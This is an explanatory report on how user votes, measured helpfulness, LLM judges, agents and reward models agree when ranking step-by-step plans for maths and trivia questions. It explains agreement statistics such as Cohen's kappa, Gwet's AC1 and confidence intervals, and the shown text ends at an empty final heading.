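# Agreement between human preferences, LLM judges and reward models on reasoning tasks

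## What are user preferences, helpfulness measures, LLM judges and reward models?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that answers questions in ordinary text. To improve one, developers need a way to tell which of two answers is better. They can use votes from users, marks from paid annotators, verdicts from a second LLM acting as a judge, or numerical scores from a reward model (a model built to score answers). This report calls each of these a signal. Developers train models on these signals and use them to rank finished models, usually assuming that the preferred answer is also correct and useful to the person who asked. Researchers can test that assumption on maths problems and factual questions, because anyone can check the answers.

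### How each signal reaches a verdict

A basketball player scores 345 points in 15 games. In every game she makes 4 free throws, worth one point each, and 5 two-pointers. How many three-pointers does she average per game?

Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) compared ten signals on the same questions in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*. They gave people this problem with one of two plans, which are step-by-step instructions that lead the reader towards the solution without stating it. Plan A works with season totals. It subtracts the free throws (60 points) and the two-pointers (150 points) from 345, which leaves 135 points, or 45 three-pointers, and then divides by 15 games. Plan B starts by dividing 345 by 15 to get 23 points a game. Of these, 4 come from free throws and 10 from two-pointers, so the remaining 9 points make 3 three-pointers. Both plans arrive at 3, so it is not obvious which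 one is better.

A *user preference* is the choice people make when they see both options. Balepur and colleagues asked users to choose between two plans before starting on the problem. Users picked the plan they thought would help them solve it more accurately and quickly, or marked a tie, and the plan with more votes won. Voters use a looser criterion on the public site Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) explains that a visitor types in any question, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes for the better one or chooses "tie" or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Chiang and colleagues used votes instead of scores because it is hard to get a large crowd of strangers to follow one scoring scheme. Neither site shows voters the solution. Some voters will work it out, but they don't have to.

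*Rated helpfulness* is a mark given to each answer, often from 1 to 5. For NVIDIA's *HelpSteer2-Preference* dataset, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had paid annotators mark pairs of answers for helpfulness, correctness and three other qualities. The same annotators then chose the better answer in each pair and said how much better it was, with no option to call the two equal. Most pairs had three to five annotators. Wang and colleagues wanted both kinds of data because an annotator can give two answers the same mark and still prefer one of them.

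*Measured helpfulness* is how well people perform when they work with a plan, regardless of their opinion of it. Balepur and colleagues gave each user one of two plans at random and showed it one step at a time. Users had 180 seconds to work, with an on-screen calculator for maths and a search tool for factual questions. The software recorded whether the user's first answer was right and how long the work took.

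There is a complication here. Nobody can try both plans on the same problem, since after the first attempt they know the answer, and the people who happened to get plan A may simply be better at maths. Balepur and colleagues corrected for this with item response theory, a method from educational testing. It estimates a skill θ for each person and a difficulty β for each combination of question and plan, and it sets the probability of a correct answer at

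1 / (1 + e^(−γ(θ − β))),

where γ stands for how sharply that item separates strong solvers from weak ones. A person whose skill equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. Solving time enters the model through the same skill and difficulty (rescaled, since seconds and success rates have different units), but only for correct attempts, because a slow failure could mean either confusion or persistence. Whichever plan comes out with the lower difficulty is the more helpful one.

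To measure *agent success*, the researchers repeated the exercise with an agent, a language model that can operate tools, in place of people. The agent ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, and followed each plan using a calculator and a search tool while the researchers recorded its accuracy and time.

An *LLM judge* receives the question, both plans and an instruction to say which is better. Balepur and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same task as their users and ran every pair twice, reversing the order the second time. A plan won only if the judge picked it both times; otherwise the result was a tie. Researchers can also show a judge a single answer and ask whether it is correct. Giving the judge a reference solution considerably changes what it bases its verdict on.

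A standard *reward model* takes a question and one answer and outputs a single number, with no explanation. If it gives plan A 1.7 and plan B 0.9, plan A ranks higher.

A *correctness label* comes from comparing the final result with a known solution. Both plans lead to 3, so both get the same passing label. The label can distinguish two answers only when one is right and the other is wrong, for instance because it stopped at 9 without converting points into baskets.

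The signals differ in price and in the evidence behind them. The prices below for paid human and machine verdicts come from Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), whose latest edition gives figures for 2026.

| Signal | Basis of the verdict | Cost | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| User preference | Text of both answers | Free access to models in exchange for votes, or $1 to over $10 per paid comparison | Leaderboards, training of reward models |
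| Rated helpfulness | Text of each answer | Paid annotators' time | Training of reward models |
| Measured helpfulness | Outcome when people use the answer | About $1 per question attempted, plus the software to log it | Research |
| Agent success | Outcome when a model uses the answer | Computing time | Research, as a stand-in for users |
| LLM judge | Text, sometimes with a reference solution | Under $0.01 per comparison | Automatic evaluation, labels for training |
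| Reward model | Text of each answer | Computing time, once someone has paid for the training data | Training of language models |
| Correctness label | Final result and known solution | Very little per answer, but somebody must supply the solution | Fixed benchmarks, training on checkable tasks |

The gap between human and machine prices seems to have widened. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimated that comparing text summaries cost $0.67 per comparison for a human and $0.06 for a language model, a ratio of about 11. Lambert's figures imply a ratio of at least 100. This comparison is rough because the two estimates cover different kinds of work, and the earlier one left out the cost of training annotators and setting up the model. Still, the price gap helps explain why developers use proxies, which are cheaper signals collected in place of the thing they want to know. Balepur and colleagues spent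 about $4,000 to measure help on 300 questions, while a language model could compare the 300 pairs of plans for less than $3 at Lambert's price.

### Three things that "helpful" can mean

Developers usually describe their target as helpfulness, a term that does not distinguish between what people like, what they say helped them, and what actually helped them.

An earlier study, *A SMART Mnemonic Sounds like "Glue Tonic"* (2024), measured votes, ratings and outcomes separately in one flashcard app. Students used mnemonics to learn vocabulary for an American graduate admissions test. For example, one mnemonic linked "benevolent" to "benefit" through a kind boss who gives employees benefits. When a student got a word wrong, the app showed one of two mnemonics for it and asked for a rating from 1 to 5. When a student got a word right, the app showed both mnemonics and asked which would help more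 with learning. It also counted how many turns each student needed before typing the correct definition. The study calls the votes and ratings "expressed" preferences and the turn counts "observed" preferences.

That division is useful, but the expressed side is mixed, because what people judge depends on the question they are asked. An Arena visitor who votes for the "better" answer may be rewarding its tone, layout or correctness. Users in the plan study were predicting their own future performance, while NVIDIA's annotators were judging how well an answer would serve someone else. Strictly speaking, only a person who has used an answer can report that it helped. Neither the NVIDIA ratings nor the flashcard ratings quite meet that condition, since the raters gave them on reading the text, before there was any result.

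User preferences are a worthwhile target alongside measured helpfulness. A mnemonic can help students learn and still offend them, so the flashcard study treats students' opinions and their learning as equally valuable goals. Balepur and colleagues similarly concede that a developer who optimised only for measured help would risk paternalism, giving people what is good for them whether they like it or not. A conflict between preferences and outcomes counts against the preferences only if someone is using them as a proxy for help or correctness. Preferences are commonly used this way, and this is the use that matters most on reasoning tasks.

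### Why researchers use maths and factual questions

Lambert asks his readers to choose between two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, and contrasts this with asking who is president of the United States. If users and an LLM judge disagree about the poems, no fact would show that either is mistaken. The basketball problem has a correct answer, 3, so a signal that favours 9 is wrong.

Questions with checkable answers supply correctness labels and let researchers score people's attempts objectively. Without objective scoring, measuring helpfulness would require its own judge. Balepur and colleagues took their maths questions from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, and their factual questions from two collections in which the solver has to chain several facts together. For example, to find where the first tsar was born, the solver must first find out who he was. Multi-step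 questions matter because a plan can do little to help or hinder someone answering a single-step question.

This choice limits the scope of the findings. Results on word problems and trivia may not hold for essays or personal advice, as Balepur and colleagues acknowledge about their own work.

Another, more basic reason to use an outside check is that preferences are relative, so an answer can win a comparison even when both answers are wrong. Lambert points out that the winning answer is often not correct in any absolute sense, only clearer, safer or less wrong than the alternative.

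Developers now train models on checkable maths problems with automatic checkers, which makes preferences and reward models less important for maths, but not irrelevant. *Step 3.5 Flash*, the technical report on an open model released in 2026, describes using a checking program for each prompt whose answer can be verified and a reward model trained on preference pairs for everything else. But a checker that looks only at the final result cannot measure whether a reader could follow the explanation. Visitors to public leaderboards can also ask whatever they like, including maths questions, and their votes decide the ranking.

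### How preferences feed the other signals

Lambert describes training from human feedback as three steps. Developers first teach a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preferences and train a reward model to predict them. Finally, they have the language model produce many answers, score these with the reward model, and adjust the language model towards high-scoring answers. They use a reward model because no team could pay people to judge every answer produced in training. Some reward models learn from comparisons, using a formula that widens the score gap between the preferred and rejected answers, while others learn to reproduce ratings.

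Leaderboards instead use the votes to score language models. Chiang and colleagues assign each model a coefficient, chosen so that a model with coefficient a beats one with coefficient b with probability 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)). Two models with equal coefficients are equally likely to win, and a model whose coefficient is 1 higher wins about 73% of the time. Arena can also account for other features of the answers, which it does to control for style. The number of votes has grown from about 240,000 in January 2024 to more than 82 million, according to the count Arena published in June 2026.

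Some of those votes are used to train reward models. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes one that NVIDIA trained on the commercially licensed part of a published set of Arena votes, a successor to the HelpSteer2 data, and synthetic safety examples. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a reward model trained on the same data. It began as a general-purpose language model, and it writes out the strengths and weaknesses of two answers before scoring each and ranking them. It nearly fits the definition of an LLM judge, except that it had an extra round of training on preferences. Lambert's textbook covers this kind of reward model and LLM judges under a single heading.

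These signals are therefore not independent. If a reward model trained on Arena votes agrees with Arena's users, its training worked, but the agreement is not new evidence about the answers. LLM judges are not independent of human preferences either, since developers use preference data to train most general-purpose models, and judges in turn label comparisons used to train other reward models. Earlier votes also influence the answers that people now vote on. According to Arena's website, which was called LMArena for a time, users' preferences have already changed how developers train models and which models they release.

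Correctness labels and measured helpfulness come from outside this loop, but correctness labels sometimes enter it through the preference data. For maths, developers sometimes create preference pairs by marking a correct solution as preferred over an incorrect one. A reward model trained on such pairs gets some direct training in correctness, while one trained only on votes learns about correctness only to the extent that the voters could tell right from wrong.

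## How is agreement between two signals calculated?

To find out whether one signal can replace another, researchers count how often both rank the same answer higher. They first reduce each signal to one verdict per pair of answers and decide how to handle ties. These decisions can change the result considerably, even on a very small set of pairs.

In the invented example below, ten people vote on each of ten pairs of plans. An LLM judge compares each pair twice, once with plan A on top and once with plan B on top.

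| Pair | Votes for A and B | Users' verdict | Judge, A on top | Judge, B on top | Judge's verdict | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7–3 | A | A | A | A | Match |
| 2 | 6–4 | A | A | A | A | Match |
| 3 | 2–8 | B | B | B | B | Match |
| 4 | 9–1 | A | B | B | B | Miss |
| 5 | 5–5 | Tie | A | A | A | Tie |
| 6 | 3–7 | B | B | B | B | Match |
| 7 | 8–2 | A | A | B | Tie | Tie |
| 8 | 4–6 | B | A | A | A | Miss |
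| 9 | 1–9 | B | B | B | B | Match |
| 10 | 6–4 | A | A | A | A | Match |

### Turning votes and scores into verdicts

The users' verdict is the majority vote, as in the study by Balepur and colleagues, which had about ten comparisons per pair. This rule ignores the size of the majority, so pair 4, where the judge disagrees with nine users out of ten, and pair 8, where it disagrees with only six, each count as one miss. The calculation also ignores how far apart two reward model scores are, and these scores are almost never tied.

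Determining the judge's verdict takes more care because LLM judges sometimes favour an answer because of its position. In pair 7, the judge picked whichever plan was on top, so the pair counts as a tie under Balepur and colleagues' rule.

Reversals are common in some models and rare in others. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) swapped the order of the answers for 17 judges, with built-in reasoning switched off or cut to a minimum. On JudgeBench, a set of answer pairs with correctness labels, the judges changed between 2% and 38% of their verdicts. Repeating a question in the same order doesn't reveal the problem. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot comparisons, Alibaba's small model Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent of the 17 when they repeated a question, but it changed 19% of its verdicts when they swapped the answers.

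The rate also depends on the material. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) had eight judges compare versions of an answer that differed only in where an advertisement appeared. A judge passed the swap test if it chose the same text in both orders or called a tie both times. Even the most consistent judges failed on about a quarter of comparisons, perhaps because texts this similar give a judge little to go on besides the order they are shown in.

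Reversals can also be settled by the judge's stated confidence instead of being counted as ties. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Feelings to Metrics*, where they also asked in both orders. If the judge in pair 7 had been more confident in A than in B, this rule would turn the tie into a match. Another option, which needs half as many judgments, is to ask once and randomise the order, as Norman and colleagues did for RewardBench, a test set for reward models. Randomising stops a preference for one position from systematically helping either answer, but it can't show which individual verdicts would have changed if the order had been reversed.

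### Three ways to count a tie

The ten pairs contain six matches, two misses and two ties. Raw agreement, the share of pairs on which the signals pick the same answer, depends on how the ties are treated.

| Tie rule | Calculation | Raw agreement | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a point | (6 + 1) / 10 | 70% | 50% |
| Dropped | 6 / 8 | 75% | 50% |
| Counted as a miss | 6 / 10 | 60% | 40% |

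The verdicts are the same in all three rows, but agreement varies by 15 percentage points. The last column shows the agreement expected if coin flips replaced the judge's verdicts on the eight untied pairs. A coin would get four right on average, which is 40% of the ten pairs if ties count as misses. So 60% under that rule and 70% under the half-point rule are both 20 points above guessing.

The more ties there are, the more the agreement figure depends on how they are counted. Suppose a judge reverses itself on 38% of 1,000 pairs, the highest rate that Norman and colleagues found on JudgeBench, and matches users on 75% of the rest. That gives 465 matches, 155 misses and 380 ties. Agreement is then 75% if ties are dropped, 65.5% if they count as half a match and 46.5% if they count as misses. The last figure is better than chance even though it is below 50%, because flipping a coin on the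 620 untied pairs would score 31% under the same rule.

Dropping ties is reasonable for measuring whether two signals agree when neither gives a tie, but it rewards a judge that abstains on hard pairs. Balepur and colleagues gave ties half a point so they could compare several proxies on the same questions. If they had dropped ties, they would have scored each proxy on a different subset.

Ai and colleagues kept ties as a third label, since a reader can be indifferent to where an advertisement goes. A tie then matches only another tie. They point out that two judges that both call many ties can agree often without having much in common. If two judges labeled pairs at random, each calling 60% of them ties and splitting the rest evenly between A and B, they would agree 44% of the time, compared with 33% if they used the three labels equally.

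### Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that takes account of guessing:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Cohen's kappa equals 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the level of chance, and less than 0 for agreement below chance. Chance agreement is the agreement expected if two raters each used every label as often as they actually did, but assigned the labels without regard to the items.

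On the eight untied pairs, the users and the judge each chose A four times and B four times. By chance, both would choose A on 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of pairs and B on another 25%, so chance agreement is 50%. Observed agreement is 75%, so kappa is (0.75 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.50.

With two labels and no ties, one balanced signal is enough to fix chance agreement at 50%. If users choose A half the time and the judge chooses it with frequency a, chance agreement is 0.5a + 0.5(1 − a) = 0.5, whatever a is. For raw agreement p, this gives

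κ = (p − 0.5) / 0.5 = 2p − 1.

When two labels are equally common, kappa is the share of agreements minus the share of disagreements. Raw agreement of 50% corresponds to a kappa of 0, 60% to 0.2, 75% to 0.5 and 90% to 0.8. The formula is also accurate for real data with nearly balanced labels. In Norman and colleagues' RewardBench results, one judge has raw agreement of 0.944, for which the formula gives a kappa of 0.888, and they report 0.886.

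On balanced pairs, kappa adds no information to raw agreement. A judge that agrees with users 60% of the time has a kappa of 0.2, which is the same result but sounds much worse. Verbal labels for kappa don't help much, because researchers use them differently. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a study that compares labels from two models, follows a common scale on which 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial", while Khandelwal (2026), in *AdversaBench*, calls roughly the same range "moderate".

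Ties change kappa as well. If the example keeps them as a third label, each signal has five A labels, four B labels and one tie. Chance agreement is 0.25 + 0.16 + 0.01 = 0.42, observed agreement is 0.60, and kappa falls from 0.50 to 0.31.

Raw agreement and kappa can be compared fairly only if both use the same tie rule. Norman and colleagues report that a judge with 85% raw agreement on MT-Bench has a kappa of only about 0.48, and they attribute the gap to chance agreement. But they put chance agreement at about one third, which would give a kappa of (0.85 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or about 0.78. Their raw figure excludes comparisons that people called a tie, while their kappa probably includes them. If so, much of the gap comes from ties rather than the correction for chance.

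### When nearly every item gets the same label

Kappa becomes hard to interpret when one label dominates. Khandelwal tried to make a small language model fail, then asked three LLM judges whether each response was a failure. Two of the judges, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-OSS 120B, agreed on 87% of the responses, but their kappa was −0.05.

The study gives the number of items as 45, but its percentages only work out for 30, the size of its pilot. With 30 items, both judges said "fail" 26 times. Llama alone passed one response, GPT-OSS alone passed three, and they never passed the same one. Chance agreement is then

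(29/30 × 27/30) + (1/30 × 3/30) = 0.873,

slightly more than the observed 0.867, so kappa comes out just below zero. (With 45 items and the same verdicts to pass, raw agreement would be 91% and kappa about −0.03, which leads to the same conclusion.)

Both figures are correct, but neither is much use alone. The 87% mostly reflects how often the small model failed, and the kappa depends almost entirely on the four responses that one of the judges passed. If the one response Llama passed had been among the three GPT-OSS passed, raw agreement would have risen to 93% and kappa to 0.47. Khandelwal recommends treating a kappa near zero in such data as a sign of lopsided labels, not as proof that the judges are unrelated, and checking which items they disagree on. The three-judge panel disagreed on seven items, of which five tested instruction-following, two tested tool use, and none tested reasoning.

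In the extreme case, one rater gives every item the same label. Norman and colleagues found that this happens with the standard way of loading RewardBench, which always puts the better answer in position A. The human label is then always "A", so observed and chance agreement both equal the share of the judge's verdicts that are "A", and every judge gets a kappa of 0, however good it is.

If both raters use the same label for every item, the formula for kappa gives 0/0. *Whose Safety?* calls kappa undefined in this case. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) instead reports a kappa of 0.00 for an item on which raters agreed in all 14 cases. Perfect agreement on a mix of labels would give a kappa of 1, so the 0.00 must be a convention for 0/0.

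For pairs of answers, shuffling which answer is called "A" balances the labels and brings chance agreement back to about 50%. This works because the names are arbitrary. Verdicts on single answers can't be balanced this way, because "pass" and "fail" have fixed meanings.

### Krippendorff's alpha and Gwet's AC1

*Krippendorff's alpha* is useful when there are more than two raters, when some verdicts are missing, or when the labels are scores on a scale. It compares disagreements:

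α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

When the signals are scores, researchers can weight each disagreement by its size, so that scores of 4 and 5 count as a smaller disagreement than scores of 1 and 5. Weighted kappa also does this for two raters.

Alpha estimates chance agreement from all raters' pooled label shares, while kappa uses each rater's shares separately. With two raters and plain labels, the results are usually close (0.34 and 0.31 for the ten pairs with ties as a label). Lopsided labels affect both in the same way, and alpha for Khandelwal's two judges is also −0.05. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports alpha for its whole panel, kappa for each pair of judges, and raw agreement alongside both, because on some questions almost every verdict was "no".

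*Gwet's AC1* is often used when most verdicts use the same label. It has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. For two labels, the estimate is 2q(1 − q), where q is the share of all verdicts that use one of the labels. Khandelwal's two judges gave 4 passes in 60 verdicts, so q is 0.067, chance agreement is 0.12 and AC1 is 0.85, compared with a kappa of −0.05 on the same 30 items.

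The 0.85 is not necessarily the true value, because AC1 can be positive even for raters who label independently of each other, as Menzner and Leidner (2026) note in *Multi-Label Agreement*. For example, suppose two judges ignore the responses and each independently says "fail" at random 95% of the time. They will agree on 90.5% of items. Chance agreement by Gwet's formula is 9.5%, so AC1 is about 0.90, but their kappa would be 0 on average.

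The choice of coefficient depends on what the researcher wants to know. AC1 suits a study of whether two raters nearly always give the same label, including the common one. A high AC1 is weak evidence that the raters can pick out the few responses that pass, so a researcher interested in that should report agreement on the rare label separately. Menzner and Leidner describe these coefficients as answers to different questions and warn against choosing one after seeing which looks best.

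A third coefficient, PABAK, sets chance agreement at 50%. *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (2026) explains that it depends only on observed agreement, p. For two labels it equals 2p − 1, which gives 0.73 for Khandelwal's judges. When labels are balanced, kappa, AC1 and PABAK all equal 2p − 1 and alpha is very close, so the choice of coefficient hardly matters for preference pairs with shuffled names. The choice can change the conclusion for pass-or-fail verdicts, which may be unbalanced.

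Some studies need more than one coefficient. Ariel and Laban (2026), in *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, scored whether reassurance in chatbot advice had taken the place of real help. They used weighted kappa for two raters' scores from 0 to 3, AC1 for the yes-or-no verdict they derived from those scores, and alpha for six raters together (four people and two language models).

The usual scales for describing agreement in words were made for kappa, and *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against applying them to AC1. In *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1*, a study of psychiatric diagnoses, one pair of raters had a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757 for the same diagnoses of one disorder. On the scale in *Whose Safety?*, that kappa is "moderate" and that AC1 is "substantial".

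### How much can chance move the result?

Even a correct calculation describes only the pairs in the sample, and another set of questions would give a somewhat different figure. The standard error measures this variation. For raw agreement p on n pairs without ties, it is

√(p(1 − p) / n).

The 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed agreement rate. If researchers repeated the study many times with new pairs, about 95% of the intervals would contain the long-run rate of agreement. The intervals at 50% agreement are as follows:

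| Pairs | Standard error | 95% interval for raw agreement | 95% interval for kappa, balanced labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.1 points | 36% to 64% | −0.28 to 0.28 |
| 150 | 4.1 points | 42% to 58% | −0.16 to 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 47% to 53% | −0.06 to 0.06 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 49% to 51% | −0.02 to 0.02 |

Halving the width of a confidence interval takes four times as many pairs. Balepur and colleagues had 150 maths questions and 150 factual questions, so each of their figures near 50% has a margin of error of about 8 points either way. Pooling the two sets would reduce the margin to just under 6 points but would hide any difference between maths and factual questions.

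Counting each tie as half a point reduces the variation in scores, which narrows the margin. If 20% of 150 pairs are ties, the margin at 50% agreement is about 7 points. Dropping those ties leaves 120 pairs and a margin of about 9 points.

The formula assumes that the pairs are independent. In each half of their study, Ai and colleagues made 1,548 comparisons, six from each of 258 conversations. At 50% agreement, 1,548 independent pairs would have a margin of error of 2.5 points. If the six comparisons from a conversation always had the same result, each half would effectively have only 258 pairs and a margin of about 6 points. The real margin is probably between the two.

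For kappa with lopsided labels, and for AC1, researchers often calculate confidence intervals with a bootstrap instead of a formula. They draw many random samples of items from the original set, with repeats allowed, and recalculate the coefficient for each sample. *Whose Safety?* drew 2,000 such samples and reported the range that held the middle 95% of results. None of these intervals accounts for errors in the labels themselves, such as a majority label that would change if other people voted.

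### What a report must state

A figure such as "75% agreement" is readable only if the report also gives:

- the two signals, and how votes or scores became one verdict per pair;
- the number of pairs, and how many came from the same question;
- the number of ties on each side and the rule for counting them, including what happens when both signals tie;
- whether the judge saw both orders, how often it reversed itself, and what happened to those pairs;
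- how often each signal used each label;
- raw agreement and a chance-corrected coefficient under the same tie rule, with an interval.

Menzner and Leidner say that researchers should choose their main coefficient in advance and report at least one alternative. Norman and colleagues ask for at least three repeated runs of an LLM judge and for results on two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correctness.

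The result of the invented example could be clearly reported in three sentences: "Users and the judge agreed on 6 of the 8 pairs on which both had a preference (75%, kappa 0.50). We dropped two other pairs, one because users split 5–5 and one because the judge changed its verdict when we swapped the order. On the remaining pairs, each signal chose A half the time." A reader can use this to work out the result under any of the three tie rules, and to see that a coin would get at least 6 out of 8 about once in every seven tries. Ten pairs are therefore far too few to show that the judge is better than a coin.

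## Which signals agreed when all were applied to the same questions?

Balepur and colleagues collected ten signals on the same 300 questions. The six reward models agreed closely with one another, and people chose the same plan as an LLM judge about two-thirds of the time. No signal predicted measured helpfulness well. The best predictor was agent success on trivia questions, which identified the plan that helped people more 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

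### Questions, plans and users

The 150 maths problems came from GSM8K. Of the 150 trivia questions, 140 came from MQuAKE and 10 from MuSiQue. Balepur and colleagues wanted questions hard enough for a plan to matter, so they kept only those that GPT-4o got wrong when told to answer without any explanation. Many of these were hard only because the wording was ambiguous or the recorded answer was wrong, and the researchers went through the whole set twice to repair them. GPT-4o's failure is weak evidence that the final questions were difficult, because the model could not write out its reasoning and was tested on some questions only before they were repaired.

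GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Qwen2 72B and Llama 3 405B, all models from 2024, each wrote both plans for about a quarter of the questions. The prompt asked for two different plans that would lead to the right answer as fast as possible, without revealing the answer or any intermediate result. Plans averaged about three steps, and the researchers checked them by hand.

The 126 users were English speakers from university courses and online forums. They earned course credit or $1 per question, and the 12 best performers on accuracy and speed each won $50. About two-thirds of users compared the two plans before each question and voted for one, then worked with a plan the software picked at random, regardless of their vote. The other third made no comparison but could switch plans partway through, and the researchers discarded attempts in which users switched.

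The study reports 5,584 comparisons and 4,388 attempts in total. The higher comparison count is odd, since a third of users made no comparisons. It probably counts each vote twice, once for each plan. That would make 2,792 votes, or about nine per pair, close to the average of 9.9 comparisons per plan in the paper's summary of its data. Each plan had between seven and nine attempts on average, depending on which of the paper's figures one uses.

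Most users had read both plans just before they received one. Someone who got the worse plan could borrow an idea from the better one, which would shrink the measured difference between them. Balepur and colleagues found that users who compared plans were about as accurate and fast on average as users who didn't, but the gap between the two plans could narrow without changing those averages.

The models received the same material in different forms. The GPT-4o agent followed each plan one step at a time, as users did. Its results come from three runs. The GPT-4o judge had to reply with a single letter, so it could not reason in writing first. The reward models scored each plan as a chatbot's reply to a user who had asked for a plan to help answer the question accurately and quickly. All six (QRM, GRM, Skywork-Reward, Nemotron, InternLM2 and ArmoRM) had scored well on RewardBench.

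### Turning accuracy and time into one measure

Each plan had so few attempts that the stronger solvers could easily end up with one plan, so Balepur and colleagues used item response theory. It models the chance of a correct answer as 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(θ − β))), where θ is the user's skill, β is the plan's difficulty and γ sets how sharply success depends on skill.

In the basketball problem, for example, plan A uses season totals and plan B uses averages per game. Users got the right answer in 30% of attempts with plan A and in every attempt with plan B. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose ten people of average skill (θ = 0) tried each plan, γ is 1 and time doesn't count. Three successes out of ten then imply a difficulty of 0.85 for plan A, because 1 / (1 + e^0.85) is 0.30.

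Plan B's difficulty is harder to estimate, because the formula only reaches 100% when the difficulty is minus infinity. The researchers avoided this with a prior, an assumption made before looking at the data, that difficulties follow a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. This pulls extreme estimates towards the middle. In the simplified example, the most probable difficulties become 0.58 for plan A and −1.63 for plan B. Plan B is more helpful because its difficulty is lower.

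If the ten people with plan B were all stronger solvers, with a skill of 1, their perfect record would be weaker evidence for the plan, and its difficulty would rise to −1.10. Plan B would still win, but by less. In the real study, nobody knew the users' skills in advance, so the model estimated them from each person's record across all their questions.

Time enters through a second formula. For correct attempts, the model expects the logarithm of the solving time to be close to

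μ + γ(β − θ),

where μ is a baseline and γ has a separate value for time. If that value is 0.3, one extra unit of difficulty makes a correct attempt about 35% slower. Each plan has a single underlying difficulty, which the model stretches and shifts separately to fit accuracy and time. The researchers required the stretch to be positive, so a plan that is harder on one measure can't count as easier on the other. They didn't set an exchange rate between seconds and correct answers. The fit to the data settles that, and a plan can win because people were faster with it even though fewer of them were right.

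The fitted model passed several checks, but these have limits. Five separate runs of the fitting procedure picked the same winner in every pair, so the calculation is stable for these data, but new users could still have produced different winners. When Balepur and colleagues fitted the model to the first 80% of each user's attempts and tested it on the rest, its fit was only about 5% worse for accuracy but about 75% worse for time. The published equations also allow γ to be negative for an individual plan, in which case a higher difficulty would mean more correct answers. The researchers confirmed that estimated helpfulness rises with accuracy and falls with time overall, but a few plans could still be reversed.

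### The agreement figures

Each cell below shows the percentage of questions on which two signals picked the same plan, first for maths and then for trivia. Ties in the users' votes or the judge's verdicts count as half a match.

| Signal | User preference | Measured helpfulness | LLM judge | Agent success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User preference | – | 52.0 / 55.7 | 67.3 / 68.7 | 55.3 / 49.0 |
| Measured helpfulness | 52.0 / 55.7 | – | 58.7 / 56.3 | 57.3 / 62.7 |
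| LLM judge | 67.3 / 68.7 | 58.7 / 56.3 | – | 52.7 / 54.3 |
| Agent success | 55.3 / 49.0 | 57.3 / 62.7 | 52.7 / 54.3 | – |
| QRM | 60.0 / 65.7 | 56.0 / 51.3 | 72.0 / 56.3 | 42.7 / 36.7 |
| GRM | 53.3 / 64.3 | 54.7 / 51.3 | 66.0 / 57.0 | 38.7 / 40.7 |
| Skywork-Reward | 66.7 / 66.3 | 51.3 / 53.3 | 71.3 / 59.0 | 43.3 / 40.0 |
| Nemotron | 54.0 / 59.7 | 60.0 / 50.7 | 66.7 / 53.7 | 40.0 / 34.7 |
| InternLM2 | 57.3 / 61.0 | 57.3 / 52.7 | 70.7 / 51.7 | 41.3 / 38.0 |
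| ArmoRM | 56.7 / 59.7 | 56.7 / 52.0 | 68.0 / 53.0 | 39.3 / 42.7 |

The reward models agreed with each other the most. Any two of them agreed on 73% to 90% of maths questions and 77% to 91% of trivia questions, and QRM and Skywork-Reward agreed most often on both. Balepur and colleagues attribute this to similar training data, so six reward models that favour the same plan are much weaker evidence than six independent opinions.

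Users and the judge agreed less often, on 67% of maths questions and 69% of trivia questions. The reward models agreed more with the judge on maths (66% to 72%, compared with 53% to 67% for users) and more with users on trivia (60% to 66%, compared with 52% to 59% for the judge). The models therefore did not share a single opinion about these plans. On trivia, the judge, GPT-4o, agreed more with users than with any reward model.

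Measured helpfulness belongs to neither group. Nemotron agreed with it most on maths (60%), and agent success agreed with it most on trivia (63%). Nemotron's agreement fell to 51% on trivia and agent success's fell to 57% on maths, so neither looks like a dependable substitute for testing plans on people.

The judge matched measured helpfulness slightly more often than users' own votes did. The researchers suggest that a third party who won't have to do the task may be less biased. But the judge led by less than one point on trivia, and its lead of about seven points on maths comes from only 150 questions.

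The paper also states that reward models are better at predicting what people and the GPT-4o judge prefer than at predicting what helps. On trivia, all six reward models matched users' votes more often than measured helpfulness. On maths, only QRM and Skywork-Reward did. InternLM2 and ArmoRM matched the two equally often, and GRM and Nemotron matched measured helpfulness more often. On maths, the claim holds mainly because the reward models agreed so well with the judge.

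### Reward models and the agent

The reward models gave the higher score to the plan that worked better for the agent on only 35% to 43% of questions, which is below chance. A developer choosing plans for this agent would have done better by always picking the lower-scored plan. Balepur and colleagues suggest that reward models learn patterns from preferences in many domains and apply them where they don't fit.

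Plan length may be part of the reason. On trivia questions, models tended to prefer the plan with more steps, while the agent did worse with more steps. An agent that must finish each step before starting the next usually takes longer over a long plan, and time counts towards agent success. The judge's results fit this explanation. On 62% of maths questions and 67% of trivia questions, GPT-4o chose the plan with which the GPT-4o agent was more accurate, but it chose the faster plan on only 45% and 52%. The study gives no such breakdown for the reward models. On maths, the number of steps predicted neither model preferences nor agent success, yet all six reward models agreed with agent success less than half the time there too.

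### Counting the ties

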